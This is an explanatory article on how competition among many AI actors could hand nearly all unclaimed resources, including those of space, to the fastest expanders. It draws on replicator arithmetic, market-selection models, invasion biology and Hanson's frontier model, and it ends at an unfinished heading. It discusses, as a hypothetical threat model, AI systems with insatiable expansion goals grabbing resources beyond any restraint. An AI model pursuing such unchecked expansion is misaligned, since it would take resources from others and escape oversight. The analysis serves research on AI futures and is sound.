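# Competition among many AI actors and the selection of the fastest resource expanders

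## The argument and the terms it uses

In the study of AI's long-run future, resource competition among many AI actors refers to a situation in which many AI systems, or groups they direct, draw on the same stock of energy and matter, and none can restrain the rest. Several writers have argued that the fastest expanders could then end up with nearly all of it, even if most actors wanted only a limited amount. The best-known version of this argument concerns the settlement of space, where the stock is enormous and nobody owns it yet.

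In a simple example, a hundred AI actors have access to 10,000 units of unowned matter. Ninety-nine of them want 10 units each and stop once they have them. The hundredth always wants more and uses whatever it gets to acquire the next unit. None of them cheats or fights. The ninety-nine end up with 990 units between them, and the hundredth, given time, takes the other 9,010, about 90 percent of the total. If there were a million units, it would end up with 99.9 percent. The result hardly depends on how many actors are willing to stop, as long as one is not.

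In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked how settlers would behave at the edge of an expanding wave of interstellar colonies, partly to help astronomers guess what alien civilisations might be doing. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) applied similar reasoning to humanity's descendants and worried that competition would eliminate consciousness and leisure. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) named the general pattern, which the LessWrong wiki page *Moloch* describes as a trap that leaves every competitor worse off and that no competitor can escape by acting alone. In a public talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith distinguished two outcomes that he thought people too often conflate.

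### Terms

An *actor* is any unit that holds resources and decides how to use them, such as a single AI system, a group of copies, a firm, a state or a colony. An actor wants something, in the sense used here, if its decisions tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. A world is *multipolar* if it has many actors and none can impose its will on the rest. Bostrom uses the contrasting term *singleton* for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the top.

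*Selection pressure* is the tendency of traits that speed growth to become more common because their bearers grow faster. This happens whether or not anyone intends or likes it. The *cosmic commons* is the unowned matter and energy in space, which go to whoever arrives first, and the *frontier* is the moving edge between claimed and unclaimed resources. Hanson thought property rights especially hard to enforce there because the claimants may be travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

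An *expansion maximiser* values growth and resource capture for their own sake. The literature often calls such an actor a "locust", a label that Carlsmith used and came to regret because it makes the actor sound like a pest. The label also suggests that the actor is mindless, which is probably wrong, since it would need to be very capable to build starships and outdo clever rivals. Some insatiable actors are not expansion maximisers. A machine built to make as many paper clips as possible, the stock example, wants metal for paper clips and loses some whenever it burns metal as fuel, whereas an expansion maximiser has no use for metal except to grow and capture more resources.

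Two further terms describe actors that might stop expanding. A *bounded goal* is one whose value to the actor has an upper limit, however many resources it gets. A *satiable goal* is one that a finite amount of resources meets fully, or nearly enough that the actor stops seeking more. A bounded goal is not necessarily satiable. Suppose an actor values R units of resources at R/(R + 10). That value never reaches 1, so the goal is bounded. The value is 0.99 at 990 units and about 0.995 at 1,980. If the actor can get the second 990 units without giving up anything it cares about, it will get them for the extra 0.005. The goal becomes satiable in practice only when the next gain is worth less to the actor than the effort of getting it.

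### The premises

With these terms the argument comes to six premises.

1. There are resources that no one has claimed.
2. Actors differ in how much of what they hold they reinvest in getting more.
3. The difference persists in their copies and successors.
4. Actors that reinvest more grow faster, and faster growers gain share.
5. No one can stop them.
6. There is enough time for the shares to shift.

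The conclusion is that the actors which reinvest most will eventually hold nearly all the resources, whatever most actors wanted at the outset.

Hanson explicitly made similar assumptions: colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, nobody enforces ownership of unsettled places, and the process runs long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. He also said that these were not the only reasonable assumptions. Any of the six premises could be false, and some look less plausible than others.

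Being software affects both how much AI actors differ and how well their dispositions persist. Checks on each copy could make copying errors negligible, as Bostrom notes, so a disposition to expand would pass intact to every copy. Guive Assadi adds in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age or die, and that it may be possible to reset one whose goals have drifted. Persistence is therefore more plausible for AI systems than for people, whose successors often disagree with them. But the same reliability would also keep an actor that is content with its resources from becoming an expander. If no expander existed at the start and copying were perfect, there would be none for competition to select.

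Bostrom doubts that anyone could keep a population in that state. New goals can also arise through learning, growth, or the recombination of parts of different minds, and preventing all of that might require a society that forbids experiment altogether. He also makes the simpler objection that preventing mutation achieves nothing if the original population already contains a few individuals bent on maximising their own numbers, because they will "proliferate and eventually dominate". The hundred-actor case is of this kind, because no actor's goal changes.

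Actors that grow faster than others necessarily gain share. The argument also assumes that actors that reinvest more will grow faster, which is less certain because returns to extra effort may diminish and success may attract opposition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge points to plankton, which compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has taken over. Part of his explanation is that once a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. This is good evidence against a single winner but weaker evidence against the selection of fast growers, since many species of plankton could coexist and still leave very little of the available sunlight to any organism that held back from growing.

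Most proposed remedies concern whether anyone can stop the expanders. Assadi describes three situations in which competitive pressure would no longer determine outcomes. In the first, a world government bans practices that are advantageous but unwanted. In the second, many actors achieve the same result through strong coordination. In the third, there is a strong *defensive advantage*, meaning that holding resources is much easier than seizing them, so each local authority could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. Bostrom sets a stricter condition, holding that only a singleton could control the process, because a lesser power that restrained itself would lose ground to powers that did not.

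The two positions are closer than they look. Bostrom's singleton can be a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that includes provision for its own enforcement, and that covers much of what Assadi means by coordination. The remaining dispute is about defence. In the example of the hundred actors, a strong defensive advantage would keep ninety-nine of them secure in their 990 units, but it would not stop the hundredth from taking the other 9,010, which nobody was defending. Once the hundredth actor held those units, the same advantage would protect it.

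Selection takes time because an advantage must last long enough to spread. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change has prevented this in recent history, since practices that suit one level of technology lose their edge at the next. If technology eventually stagnates, that obstacle will disappear. Selection in space also has an outer limit, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable. But AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection might not take long. Bostrom adds that actors who foresee defeat may give up their less competitive pursuits in advance, in which case the effects of selection would appear before much selection had occurred.

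### Wasteful race and replacement

Even if all six premises hold, it is not obvious what has gone wrong, or for whom. Carlsmith distinguishes a *wasteful race*, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would, from *replacement*, in which one kind of actor displaces the others, which can happen without waste.

In a made-up example, two actors can reach the same 100 units of unclaimed matter. If both travel slowly, each collects 50 units, uses 5 on the journey and keeps 45. If both hurry, each still collects 50 but uses 25 and keeps 25. If only one hurries, it collects all 100 and keeps 75, and the slow one gets nothing. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both end up with 25 units instead of the 45 they would have kept if both had travelled slowly. Carlsmith's everyday example is an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller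 arsenals. The *Moloch* page gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with their peers and end up with no more grant money than before.

Agreement can prevent a wasteful race. If both travellers can commit to going slowly, and each can trust the other's commitment, each gains 20 units. This may be very hard to arrange, especially across interstellar distances, but Carlsmith counts wasteful races as the easier problem because no one wants the waste, so neither party has a reason to want an agreement to fail. He is optimistic about avoiding many such races, partly because he hopes better technology will make coordination easier.

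Replacement is different because, in the hundred-actor case, no resources are destroyed and there is no other division of the matter that all hundred would prefer. Bostrom describes two ways one kind of actor can lose out to another. It may lose its resources and go extinct, or it may keep them indefinitely while its share of the total shrinks. The spread of farming, Assadi's historical example, adds a third. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over it, and the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Those who took up farming survived but lost their way of life. Early farmers were also hungrier and sicker than the foragers they displaced, so almost no one would have chosen this outcome in advance.

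Whether a dwindling share is a loss depends on what the actor wants. It is no loss to one of the ninety-nine if its 10 units are safe and its goal is fully satiable. Bostrom still calls the dwindling share a disaster because the resources could have served better purposes, but that objection matters only to someone who cares how the whole stock is used. He also questions whether the smaller holders could keep their property forever against much larger neighbours. If he is right, even actors with satiable goals could lose the resources they need.

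If an expansion maximiser replaces one of the two travellers and both hurry, it collects 50 units, the same as under the agreement, but sooner. The 25 units it burns are no loss to it, because it had no other use for them. It therefore has no reason to give up speed for the savings the agreement offers. A paper-clip maker would sign, because it has a use for the units saved. Carlsmith imagines an expansion maximiser that reaches a new galaxy and burns it to arrive at the next one perhaps 1 percent sooner. That trade would appal anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for making paper clips. Whether burning resources actually gives such a lead is a separate question. The answer determines how far the strategy-stealing assumption holds, which is the idea that actors with good values can match any competitor's strategy.

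Some bargaining is still possible. An expansion maximiser might accept a boundary if fighting over it would reduce its growth by more than the disputed territory would add. But it has no reason to accept a limit on expansion itself, which is what the others would need. If the other actors agree among themselves to go slowly, they save fuel and leave more for the one that did not join the agreement. Carlsmith's answer is to prevent such actors from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. That requires so much control over everyone else that he finds it frightening in its own right.

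A wasteful race may also lead to replacement. Actors that race reluctantly, for the sake of something else, could lose ground to actors that have come to value racing itself, so selection pressure may make reluctance rarer. The longer the race runs, the fewer actors may be willing to join an agreement that everyone would have welcomed early on.

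## How unequal growth shifts resources to the fastest expanders

That faster growers gain share is a matter of arithmetic, and the same arithmetic shows how long the shift takes. Let s be the fraction of all claimed resources that one actor holds, and g the rate at which its holdings grow. Let G be the average growth rate of all the actors, counting each in proportion to its share. Then

ds/dt = s × (g − G)

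where ds/dt is the speed at which the share changes. The share rises while the actor grows faster than the average and falls while it grows more slowly. Game theorists call this the replicator equation.

Suppose 100 actors start with equal holdings, and 99 of them grow by 2 percent a year while one grows by 3 percent. At the start G, the growth rate of total holdings, is 2.01 percent, because the fast actor holds only a hundredth of the total. In the first year the fast actor's share rises from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent, and each of the others loses about a ten-thousandth of its share, too little to notice. After a century the fast actor has 2.6 percent. After about 470 years it holds as much as the other 99 together, and after about 940 years it holds 99 percent.

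The fast actor starts with 1/99 as much as the others combined, and that ratio grows by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year. It reaches 1 after about 470 years, when the fast actor matches the others' combined holdings. The table shows the result for this case and for two others with much faster growth.

| The other actors | The fast actor | Years until it equals 99 others together | Years until it holds 99 percent | Years until it would equal 999,999 others together |
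|---|---|---|---|---|
| grow 2% a year | grows 3% a year | about 470 | about 940 | about 1,420 |
| double every 12 months | doubles every 11 months | about 73 | about 146 | about 219 |
| stop growing | doubles every year | under 7 | just over 13 | about 20 |

The gap between growth rates and how long it lasts matter much more than the number of competitors. With ten thousand times as many competitors, the fastest expander takes only about three times as long to dominate. A lead of one percentage point that disappears after fifty years raises an actor's share from 1 percent of the total to only 1.6 percent.

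The table's figures also hold only if there is always more to claim. If a hundred actors start with 1,000 tonnes of matter each, and ninety-nine double their holdings every 12 months while one doubles every 11, together they hold the mass of the Earth after about 55 years. The fastest has only a quarter of it. If that were all the matter within reach, it would run out before the fastest actor had overtaken the rest combined. If ninety-nine actors instead stayed at 1,000 tonnes each and one doubled every year, that one would take about 62 years to claim the same mass, and it would hold practically all of it. So when the stock is limited, an actor that grows a little more slowly than the leader loses far less than one that doesn't grow at all.

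An actor's holdings can grow while its share falls. In the case of 2 and 3 percent growth, each of the ninety-nine slower actors has about 11,000 times its original holdings by the time the fast actor holds as much as all of them combined, although each slower actor's share has halved to 0.5 percent. An actor's holdings shrink only if someone takes them or it gives them up. Once actors have claimed everything, the average growth rate G is zero, and one actor can grow only if another's holdings shrink. Whether it can do so depends on how many resources the others need to defend what they hold.

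The replicator equation holds for any set of holdings, whatever makes them grow, so it yields predictions only when combined with an account of why some actors grow faster than others. Growth rates may depend on which other actors are present, as with Millidge's plankton, which do worse as they become common. Clever players also need not drive out those who have simply inherited an inferior strategy. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) shows this for players who always choose the best reply to what the population did in the previous period.

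### Saving and investing

In economic models, growth rates depend largely on saving. An actor that consumes less of its income has more to invest, so selection might favour whoever saves most. Two lines of work from the early 1990s examined this idea more precisely and reached different answers.

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked which preferences natural selection would leave in a human population that grows until resources limit it. In their model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can support. These people act as if they gave the welfare of every future generation the same weight as their own. They therefore save at the golden-rule rate, which gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain indefinitely.

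That rate is well below 100 percent. In a made-up economy, yearly output is the square root of the capital stock, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. If people save 20 percent of output, consumption settles at 3.2 units a year. At 50 percent, it settles at 5. At 80 percent, it falls back to 3.2, because most output goes to replacing worn-out capital.

So the winning lineage in this model does not maximise expansion. A lineage grows by having children, who have to eat, so one that hoarded capital and starved its children would die out. A factory that built only copies of itself would not face this constraint, since its capital and its offspring would be the same thing. The model also describes a world that is already full. The preferences that remain at its equilibrium may not be those of whoever reaches unclaimed land first.

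This fits actual behaviour poorly. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, points out that people in developed Western countries save well below the golden-rule rate, though some Asian countries come closer. Risk is one possible reason. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, showed that selection favours less patience when dangers to survival strike a whole population at once than when they strike individuals independently. Or selection on human saving may be slow and not yet finished.

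In "Evolution and Market Behavior" (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley modeled a market in which each trader follows a fixed rule for how much of its wealth to save and how to divide the savings among assets whose payoffs depend on chance. They restate the main result in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). If a single trader's rule always gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices settle where they would if it were the only trader. A trader has such a rule if it saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else and spreads its savings over the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

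The condition about probabilities rules out reckless growth. Suppose one asset doubles the stake if a coin lands heads and pays nothing otherwise, another does the same for tails, and the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A trader that puts everything on heads earns 20 percent a round on average, more than under any other rule. But a single tail ruins it, and its chance of lasting ten rounds is 0.6 percent. A trader that puts 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails gains 20 percent of its wealth on heads and loses 20 percent on tails. In the long run its wealth grows by about 2 percent a round, and it never goes broke. An expander that stakes everything on one voyage risks ruin like the first trader. If it could send a thousand craft whose fates were independent, it would come close to the average return, and taking large risks would be much more worthwhile.

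Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, replaced the fixed rules with traders who maximise their own expected utility. They found that survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose that one trader knows the coin's true odds and reinvests 95 percent of its wealth each round, while a second thinks the coin is fair and reinvests 98 percent. The second trader's mistake lowers its growth by about 2 percent a round, but its extra saving raises it by about 3 percent, so it eventually owns nearly everything. An actor that reinvests more can therefore outgrow one that understands the world better.

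In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list message written a year before his paper on the cosmic commons, Hanson (1997) took from the 1992 paper the idea that selection favours very patient, somewhat cautious investors whose beliefs are close to the truth. He expected the advantage of patience to grow as people found ways other than sexual reproduction to pass on information.

How far these theorems apply to a frontier is less clear. The 2006 result on patience and beliefs assumes complete markets, where traders can insure against or bet on every possible outcome, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Settling space would violate the second assumption for a very long time. Blume and Easley show in an extension that when resources grow quickly, survival also depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to a trader. A trader for whom it loses value slowly can take over even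 if that trader would have vanished in a bounded economy. This puts actors with bounded goals at a further disadvantage, because they gain little from additional resources and so have little reason to postpone consumption to have more later.

Selection can also fail when markets are incomplete. Some traders may be so optimistic about an asset that they push up its price, and well-informed traders may then sensibly consume more and save less until they drop out of the market. Death can also prevent selection. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), traders die and new ones enter, and the well-informed die before their more accurate beliefs have had time to pay off. The richest traders at any moment are those who made bold bets and got lucky. This exception may matter less for AI systems because they need not die.

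In the market models, the losers' consumption falls towards zero if the economy is bounded, even though nobody steals from them. Impatient traders sell claims on their future income to patient ones so that they can consume more now. This qualifies the point about shares and holdings, since a small holder may lose what it has through voluntary trades. An actor that kept its 10 units and refused to borrow against them would be safe from this, but others could still take them by force.

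### Toads and beetles at the frontier

These models do not include geography. At a frontier, an actor can also get ahead by moving, and may do so even if it multiplies more slowly than the actors behind it. Hanson's interstellar model depends on a similar effect, and biologists have measured the effect in animals.

In 1935 people brought cane toads from Hawai'i to northeastern Australia to control insect pests. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads advanced by 1 to 15 km a year in the first decades and later by 55 to 60 km a year. In *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006) proposed that the toads had become better travellers over the generations. Richard Shine, one of the team, told *Nature* that long-legged toads moved faster and reached new areas first, and that toads at the front had longer legs than those in older populations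 (reported in The Register's *Oz cane toads stretch their legs*, 2006). But *It is lonely at the front* later reported that relative leg length fell as the toads crossed Australia and rose again only near the front. Direct measurements of how far toads travel are therefore better evidence than their anatomy.

Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) called the mechanism spatial sorting in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*. In every generation the fastest toads travel farthest, so they end up together at the front. They breed with each other because few other toads are there, and their offspring inherit their speed. The fastest of those offspring then form the next front. Speed builds up whether or not it helps a toad survive or have more young. Sorting requires only that the toads with a trait arrive first, whereas in ordinary selection, as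 in the replicator equation, a trait spreads because its bearers leave more descendants. In practice the two often work together, since the first arrivals also find food with few competitors.

Later fieldwork supports this, with limits. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, pooled 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, where the species is native, and in Hawai'i and Australia. Across tropical Australia, the distance toads moved each day rose from about 20 metres to about 200. Toads bred in captivity partly inherit their parents' tendency to travel, which suggests that the change is evolved and not just a response to local conditions. Toads seem to have first stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and only later begun to travel farther in a night. Cane toads everywhere can travel fast, but those at the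 tropical front do so whenever conditions allow.

In Hawai'i, however, the toads remained sedentary, as did those on Australia's southern front, which advanced less than 10 km a year. Shine and colleagues think that Hawai'i had too little empty habitat and that its dry, porous ground made long journeys risky. In the south, cold nights probably held the toads back. So sorting for speed seems to require a large expanse of fairly uniform habitat ahead of the front. Interstellar space may not meet this condition, because its habitable places are small and very far apart.

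The toads invaded Australia only once, and the land changed as the front moved west, so fieldwork alone cannot show how much of the acceleration came from sorting. In January 2017, two teams published laboratory experiments that isolated its effect. Both teams let beetles spread along a row of connected containers, generation after generation. In half the populations, the experimenters mixed all the beetles after each round of movement and put them back at random, keeping the number in each container the same. This left the crowding unchanged but prevented fast beetles from staying together at the front.

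Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, compared 28 undisturbed populations of red flour beetles with 29 shuffled ones, each started with 20 adults. Over eight generations, the undisturbed populations spread 6 percent faster on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 11.6 percent), and the variance in the distance they covered was almost twice as large. The team then raised offspring from different parts of the rows under identical conditions. At low density, offspring from the front were 92 percent more likely to leave their container than offspring from the starting point, and 35 percent more likely than offspring from shuffled populations, though the second difference is less certain because its confidence interval just includes zero.

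The beetles at the front also multiplied about 10 percent more slowly than the shuffled populations. Slower growth alone would reduce the speed of their spread, which for a simple expanding wave is 2√(rD) by a standard approximation, where r is the growth rate at low density and D measures how readily individuals spread out. Because the formula multiplies r by D, a gain of about 11 percent in D offsets a 10 percent loss in r, and the beetles' D rose by more than that. An actor that multiplies more slowly can therefore still take the most territory at an open frontier.

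In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) ran the same kind of test on bean beetles, with nine undisturbed populations and nine shuffled ones, each starting from 50 beetles. After ten generations, the undisturbed populations had spread 8.9 percent farther. In later tests, their descendants travelled farther than descendants of the shuffled beetles but reproduced at the same rate. The variance in speed between populations was 41 times as large in the undisturbed group. Most undisturbed populations were faster than most shuffled ones, but the two slowest populations were also undisturbed. An estimate of variance from nine populations is imprecise, but the effect is in the same direction as in the flour beetles.

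Both teams suspect that chance at the thin edge of the population caused part of this. Only a few animals colonized each new patch, sometimes just one or two in the bean-beetle experiment, and their descendants colonized the next. Harmful genes can spread across a large territory if those few animals carry them, and useful genes can disappear if none of them do. Biologists call this gene surfing. It could explain why the flour beetles at the front multiplied more slowly, and why some populations of bean beetles became worse travellers. Neither team traced the genes involved, so this remains an inference. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues also checked for a trade-off between fast movement and growth, and found almost no correlation between the two.

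Exact copying may reduce the role of chance. Ochocki and Miller contrast their beetles with asexual plants, in which other researchers found that evolution made replicate populations spread more alike. Ochocki and Miller suggest that when asexual lineages are mixed, the fastest one takes over the front of the spreading population. AI systems that copied themselves exactly would be more like the plants than the beetles in this respect, although researchers dispute whether selection among AI systems is Darwinian.

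Newer work has mostly added complications. *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range expansion phase* reports, from 60 flour-beetle populations drawn from a single stock, that evolution was more predictable while the beetles were settling into a new environment than while they were spreading. In *Living on the Edge*, a review of research on many invasive species, Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues (2026) describe fronts that stall even though suitable habitat lies ahead. This can happen when populations grow poorly at low numbers, so the pioneers never get established. A space colony that needed a minimum size to survive might have the same trouble. The review also covers traits other than speed. For example, garlic mustard at the front of its invasion puts more into chemicals that suppress competing plants than populations that have been in place longer.

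### The spread of farming

Unlike the toads and beetles, which spread over ground that none of their own kind occupied, farmers spread over land where foragers already lived. Assadi describes this as a competition for territory that lasted thousands of years. Farmers could have overtaken foragers with only a very small advantage in growth. If they had started as 1 percent of the population, and their numbers had grown just 0.1 percent a year faster than those of foragers, they would have reached half of the total after about 4,600 years, and few people alive at any point would have noticed the shift.

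Assadi calls competition "at least a plausible interpretation" of this history, but farming may also have spread by imitation. The biologist George C. Williams, whom Blume and Easley cite, compared the spread of culture to that of an infection, because ideas also pass between people who are not parent and child. If farming spread mainly this way, the farmers' share rose because foragers took up farming, not because farming families had more children or won more fights. Ancestry can help distinguish these explanations, since foragers who copied their neighbours would have left many descendants among later farmers, while foragers who lost their land would have left few. The answer may well differ by region.

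Competition with farmers also cannot explain why the first farmers started, since they had no farming neighbours to keep up with. It is hard to know what foragers would have chosen. They could have rejected farming because of early farmers' poor health only if they had foreseen it, and Assadi accepts that choosing a future takes a great deal of knowledge as well as coordination. People who planted a few crops in a lean year may have preferred each step to the alternative. If so, the world's foragers might have seen no reason to forbid farming even if they had been able to do so together.

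## Hanson's model of an interstellar frontier

The colonists in Hanson's 1998 paper plan their spread, unlike toads and beetles. They choose how long to stay in a place, how many craft to send on and how far to send them. Hanson asked which choices would remain at the front of the colonization wave after a great many generations. He calls the craft *seeds* and the resource-rich places where they land, such as star systems, *oases*. A seed turns local matter and energy into a growing economy, which later launches its own seeds.

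Hanson's argument requires varied values, independent colonies and a long process of selection. He also assumes that the first seed to land at an unsettled oasis gets it, and that technology has stopped improving, which he finds plausible once physical laws are well known and engineers have explored most designs. In his model, oases are alike and evenly spread, and a seed flies past many of them before it lands, so their exact positions don't matter.

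Variety among colonists matters only at the start. The equations describe a front after selection has occurred, and Hanson treats all colonies there as having the same preferences and technology.

### The leading-edge rule

Let R be the resources that a colony can spend on seeds when it launches them, after paying for the launch site. Let C be the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. The colony launches R/C seeds, and the number it can expect to survive is

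G = R / (C × A)

R rises with s, the number of years the colony has been growing, and A rises with x, the distance to the next oasis. A colony can therefore increase G by waiting longer or choosing a nearer oasis, but both slow its advance. If seeds fly at speed v, a generation lasts T = s + x/v years, ignoring the time a seed needs to stop. The lineage then advances at an average speed of x/T.

Hanson's rule is that the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose choices maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If G stayed below 1, the lineage would shrink with every generation and die out. If G could stay above 1, some colony could launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still leave more than one descendant. Its descendants would pull ahead, multiply in empty space, and become the new front. This process would repeat until no faster strategy left at least one survivor.

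So at a stable front G equals 1. However many seeds an oasis launches, on average one of them founds a colony.

### A worked case

This example uses invented numbers, not Hanson's. Suppose that a colony s years old has (s/10)³ units of resources to use, that each seed takes one unit, and that all seeds fly at half the speed of light. A colony must launch e^(x/10) seeds for one to survive a flight of x light-years, which is about 3 seeds for 10 light-years and 20 for 30.

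If exactly one seed survives, (s/10)³ = e^(x/10), so x = 30 ln(s/10). Seeds take two years to cross each light-year, so the average speed is x/(s + 2x). This is highest when x/s, the distance travelled per year of waiting, is highest. The ratio ln(s/10)/s peaks where ln(s/10) = 1, so s = 10e, or about 27 years. The fastest sustainable colony therefore waits about 27 years and then sends about 20 seeds 30 light-years. One seed survives, and the average speed is about 0.34c.

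| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Light-years flown | Years per generation | Average speed | Years behind the fastest after 10,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.4 | 12 | 39 | 0.31c | about 3,300 |
| 27 | 20 | 30 | 87 | 0.34c | 0 |
| 60 | 216 | 54 | 168 | 0.32c | about 2,100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 69 | 238 | 0.29c | about 5,400 |

After a colony has waited 27 years, one more year would add 11 percent to its resources and 1.1 light-years to its range, the same as its average gain in range per year so far. After 60 years, another year adds only half a light-year. A colony that waits 60 years launches with more than ten times the resources of one that leaves at 27, but its lineage still arrives about 24 of its rival's generations too late.

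Colonists who multiply quickly but advance slowly fall behind the frontier. Colonies that launched after 27 years but aimed only 5 light-years ahead would each found 12 new ones every 37 years, and they would advance at 0.13c. Their numbers would grow rapidly until they ran out of empty oases, and by then the front would long since have passed through the region beyond. *The Great Filter*, another essay from 1998, says colonists would be pushed towards the fastest feasible economic growth, but in the frontier model growth matters only insofar as colonists can use it to cover distance.

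By the same arithmetic, the front is hard to police. Anyone trying to catch colonists already ahead must exceed the fastest sustainable speed, so G is below 1 and the pursuers dwindle with each hop. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list reply to Wei Dai, Hanson (1998) estimated that the resources needed to catch up grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. With the numbers above, pursuers advancing at 0.36c would keep at best 63 percent of their colonies each generation and gain 1.3 light-years. To close a lead of 10 light-years, they would have to start with about 32 colonies for every one that caught up. For a lead of 100 light-years, they would need about a million billion. Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

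### Hurry, patience and the time to leave

Most seeds die on the way, so anything that helps them survive matters greatly. Hanson calls a seed's ability to withstand the journey its *hardness*. If the risk per light-year is constant and doubling the hardness halves it, then doubling the hardness reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to its square root. Where a trillion ordinary seeds would be needed, a million seeds twice as hard would be enough, or a thousand seeds four times as hard. In the worked case, doubling the hardness without using more resources would raise the speed of the front from 0.34c to 0.41c.

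Hanson seems to overstate how far colonists should harden their seeds. He writes that they should continue until each further 1 percent of hardness raises the cost by at least A percent, where A is the number of seeds needed for one survivor. With constant risk, his own equation gives the natural logarithm of A instead, which is 3 rather than 20 in the worked case.

Colonists at the front are in a hurry because landing a year earlier gives a colony another year to grow before it launches, which in the worked case yields 11 percent more seeds. They are also infinitely patient about some investments, because in a wave that moves steadily and keeps its shape, the value of a landing depends only on its distance from the front. A landing 1,000 years from now and 344 light-years farther out is therefore worth as much to them as a landing here today. Selection favoured patience in the market models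 too, but here it extends only to investments whose returns keep up with the wave, so a colony would place almost no value on a monument that stayed in one place.

In Hanson's model, it makes sense for a colony to launch seeds only once its growth has begun to slow. Suppose that its resources grow exponentially at a steady rate and that the risk per light-year is constant. Waiting twice as long squares the number of seeds, which can then fly twice as far and still leave one survivor. The distance gained per year of waiting stays the same, so if each launch also takes a fixed amount of resources, such as those needed to build a launcher, one long hop is better than two short ones. If growth is speeding up, the long wait is better still.

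Hanson applied his model to the solar system. Economic growth has tended to accelerate over human history, so colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave in earnest until that trend had reversed. This holds only if the earliest colonists behave roughly like those selection would produce much later. Hanson says the start of colonization needs separate study, with more attention to risk and changing technology.

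### Stragglers

Seeds land a little early or late, and these differences add up, so most lineages fall behind the front. Hanson assumes that they still have their ancestors' preferences and so keep trying to catch up, although other colonists have already taken many of the good oases ahead of them. Colonists behind the front therefore stay longer at each oasis, accept a wider range of oases, and devote more resources to finding out which ones are free. If the hardness of seeds is fixed, each generation also launches more seeds and flies them more slowly. The lineage grows in number but on average falls farther behind.

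An oasis that offers less than a certain rate of growth isn't worth the time it takes to exploit, even for colonists who have fallen far behind. If a mass launch slows growth in the remaining economy, whoever is still there wants to leave as soon as possible.

The worked case assumes a constant risk per light-year, so it cannot be extended to these colonists. If they cared only about the expected number of surviving seeds, they would always do better to fly on than to land in a crowded region, and no seed would ever land. Hanson points out this absurdity. His results for the region behind the front require either a risk that rises with distance or risk-averse colonists.

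### What the wildfire leaves

Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire in the cosmic commons. The fire turns the kindling to charcoal and ash but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. A few untouched saplings survive, with few competitors for a long way around. He thought the solar system might be one of these saplings.

In Hanson's model, settlers would use up only the resources that support fast enough growth. In the worked case, a colony stays only while its resources are growing by more than 11 percent a year, so it would not wait to exploit matter that could support 5 percent growth, however much of it there is. A reader on a mailing list asked what settlers could use up, since they would hardly destroy phosphorus atoms. Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, replied that the wave would consume whatever let a seed grow quickly into a new launch site. If seeds grew faster in comets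 than in asteroids, for example, the wave might leave systems with plenty of asteroids and few comets. Projects such as collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile. Knowing who reaches the resources first therefore does not settle how much of them would be used up.

The resources that colonists leave behind in the model matter to astronomy because nearby space looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light, and vast clouds of gas and dust also appeared to be unused. The obvious explanation is that nobody has ever been there, but under the model, colonists could also have passed through long ago and taken only what they could use quickly. If they did, there should be a "wall" of fresh activity at some distance, wrecked seeds and abandoned mines nearer by, and a shortage of the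 resources that support the fastest growth. As of 1998, astronomers had neither found these signs nor ruled them out.

A second, slower wave could follow the first and live on the resources it left. Hanson calculated that if both started from the same place and the second had less than 79 percent of the first's speed, it would reach less than half of the first's volume, because volume rises with the cube of distance. But the second wave can be faster than that. In the worked case, the colonists who wait 60 years travel at 93 percent of the front's speed, so at any late date they have reached about 81 percent of its volume. If they mainly want slow-burning resources, they lose much less by being behind the front than their position suggests.

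This weakens the inference that the fastest expanders will hold nearly everything. The 1998 model predicts who will be at the front and who will get the resources that the front consumes, but not who will get the rest. Hanson listed slower waves first among the paper's omissions.

### Where the model may fail

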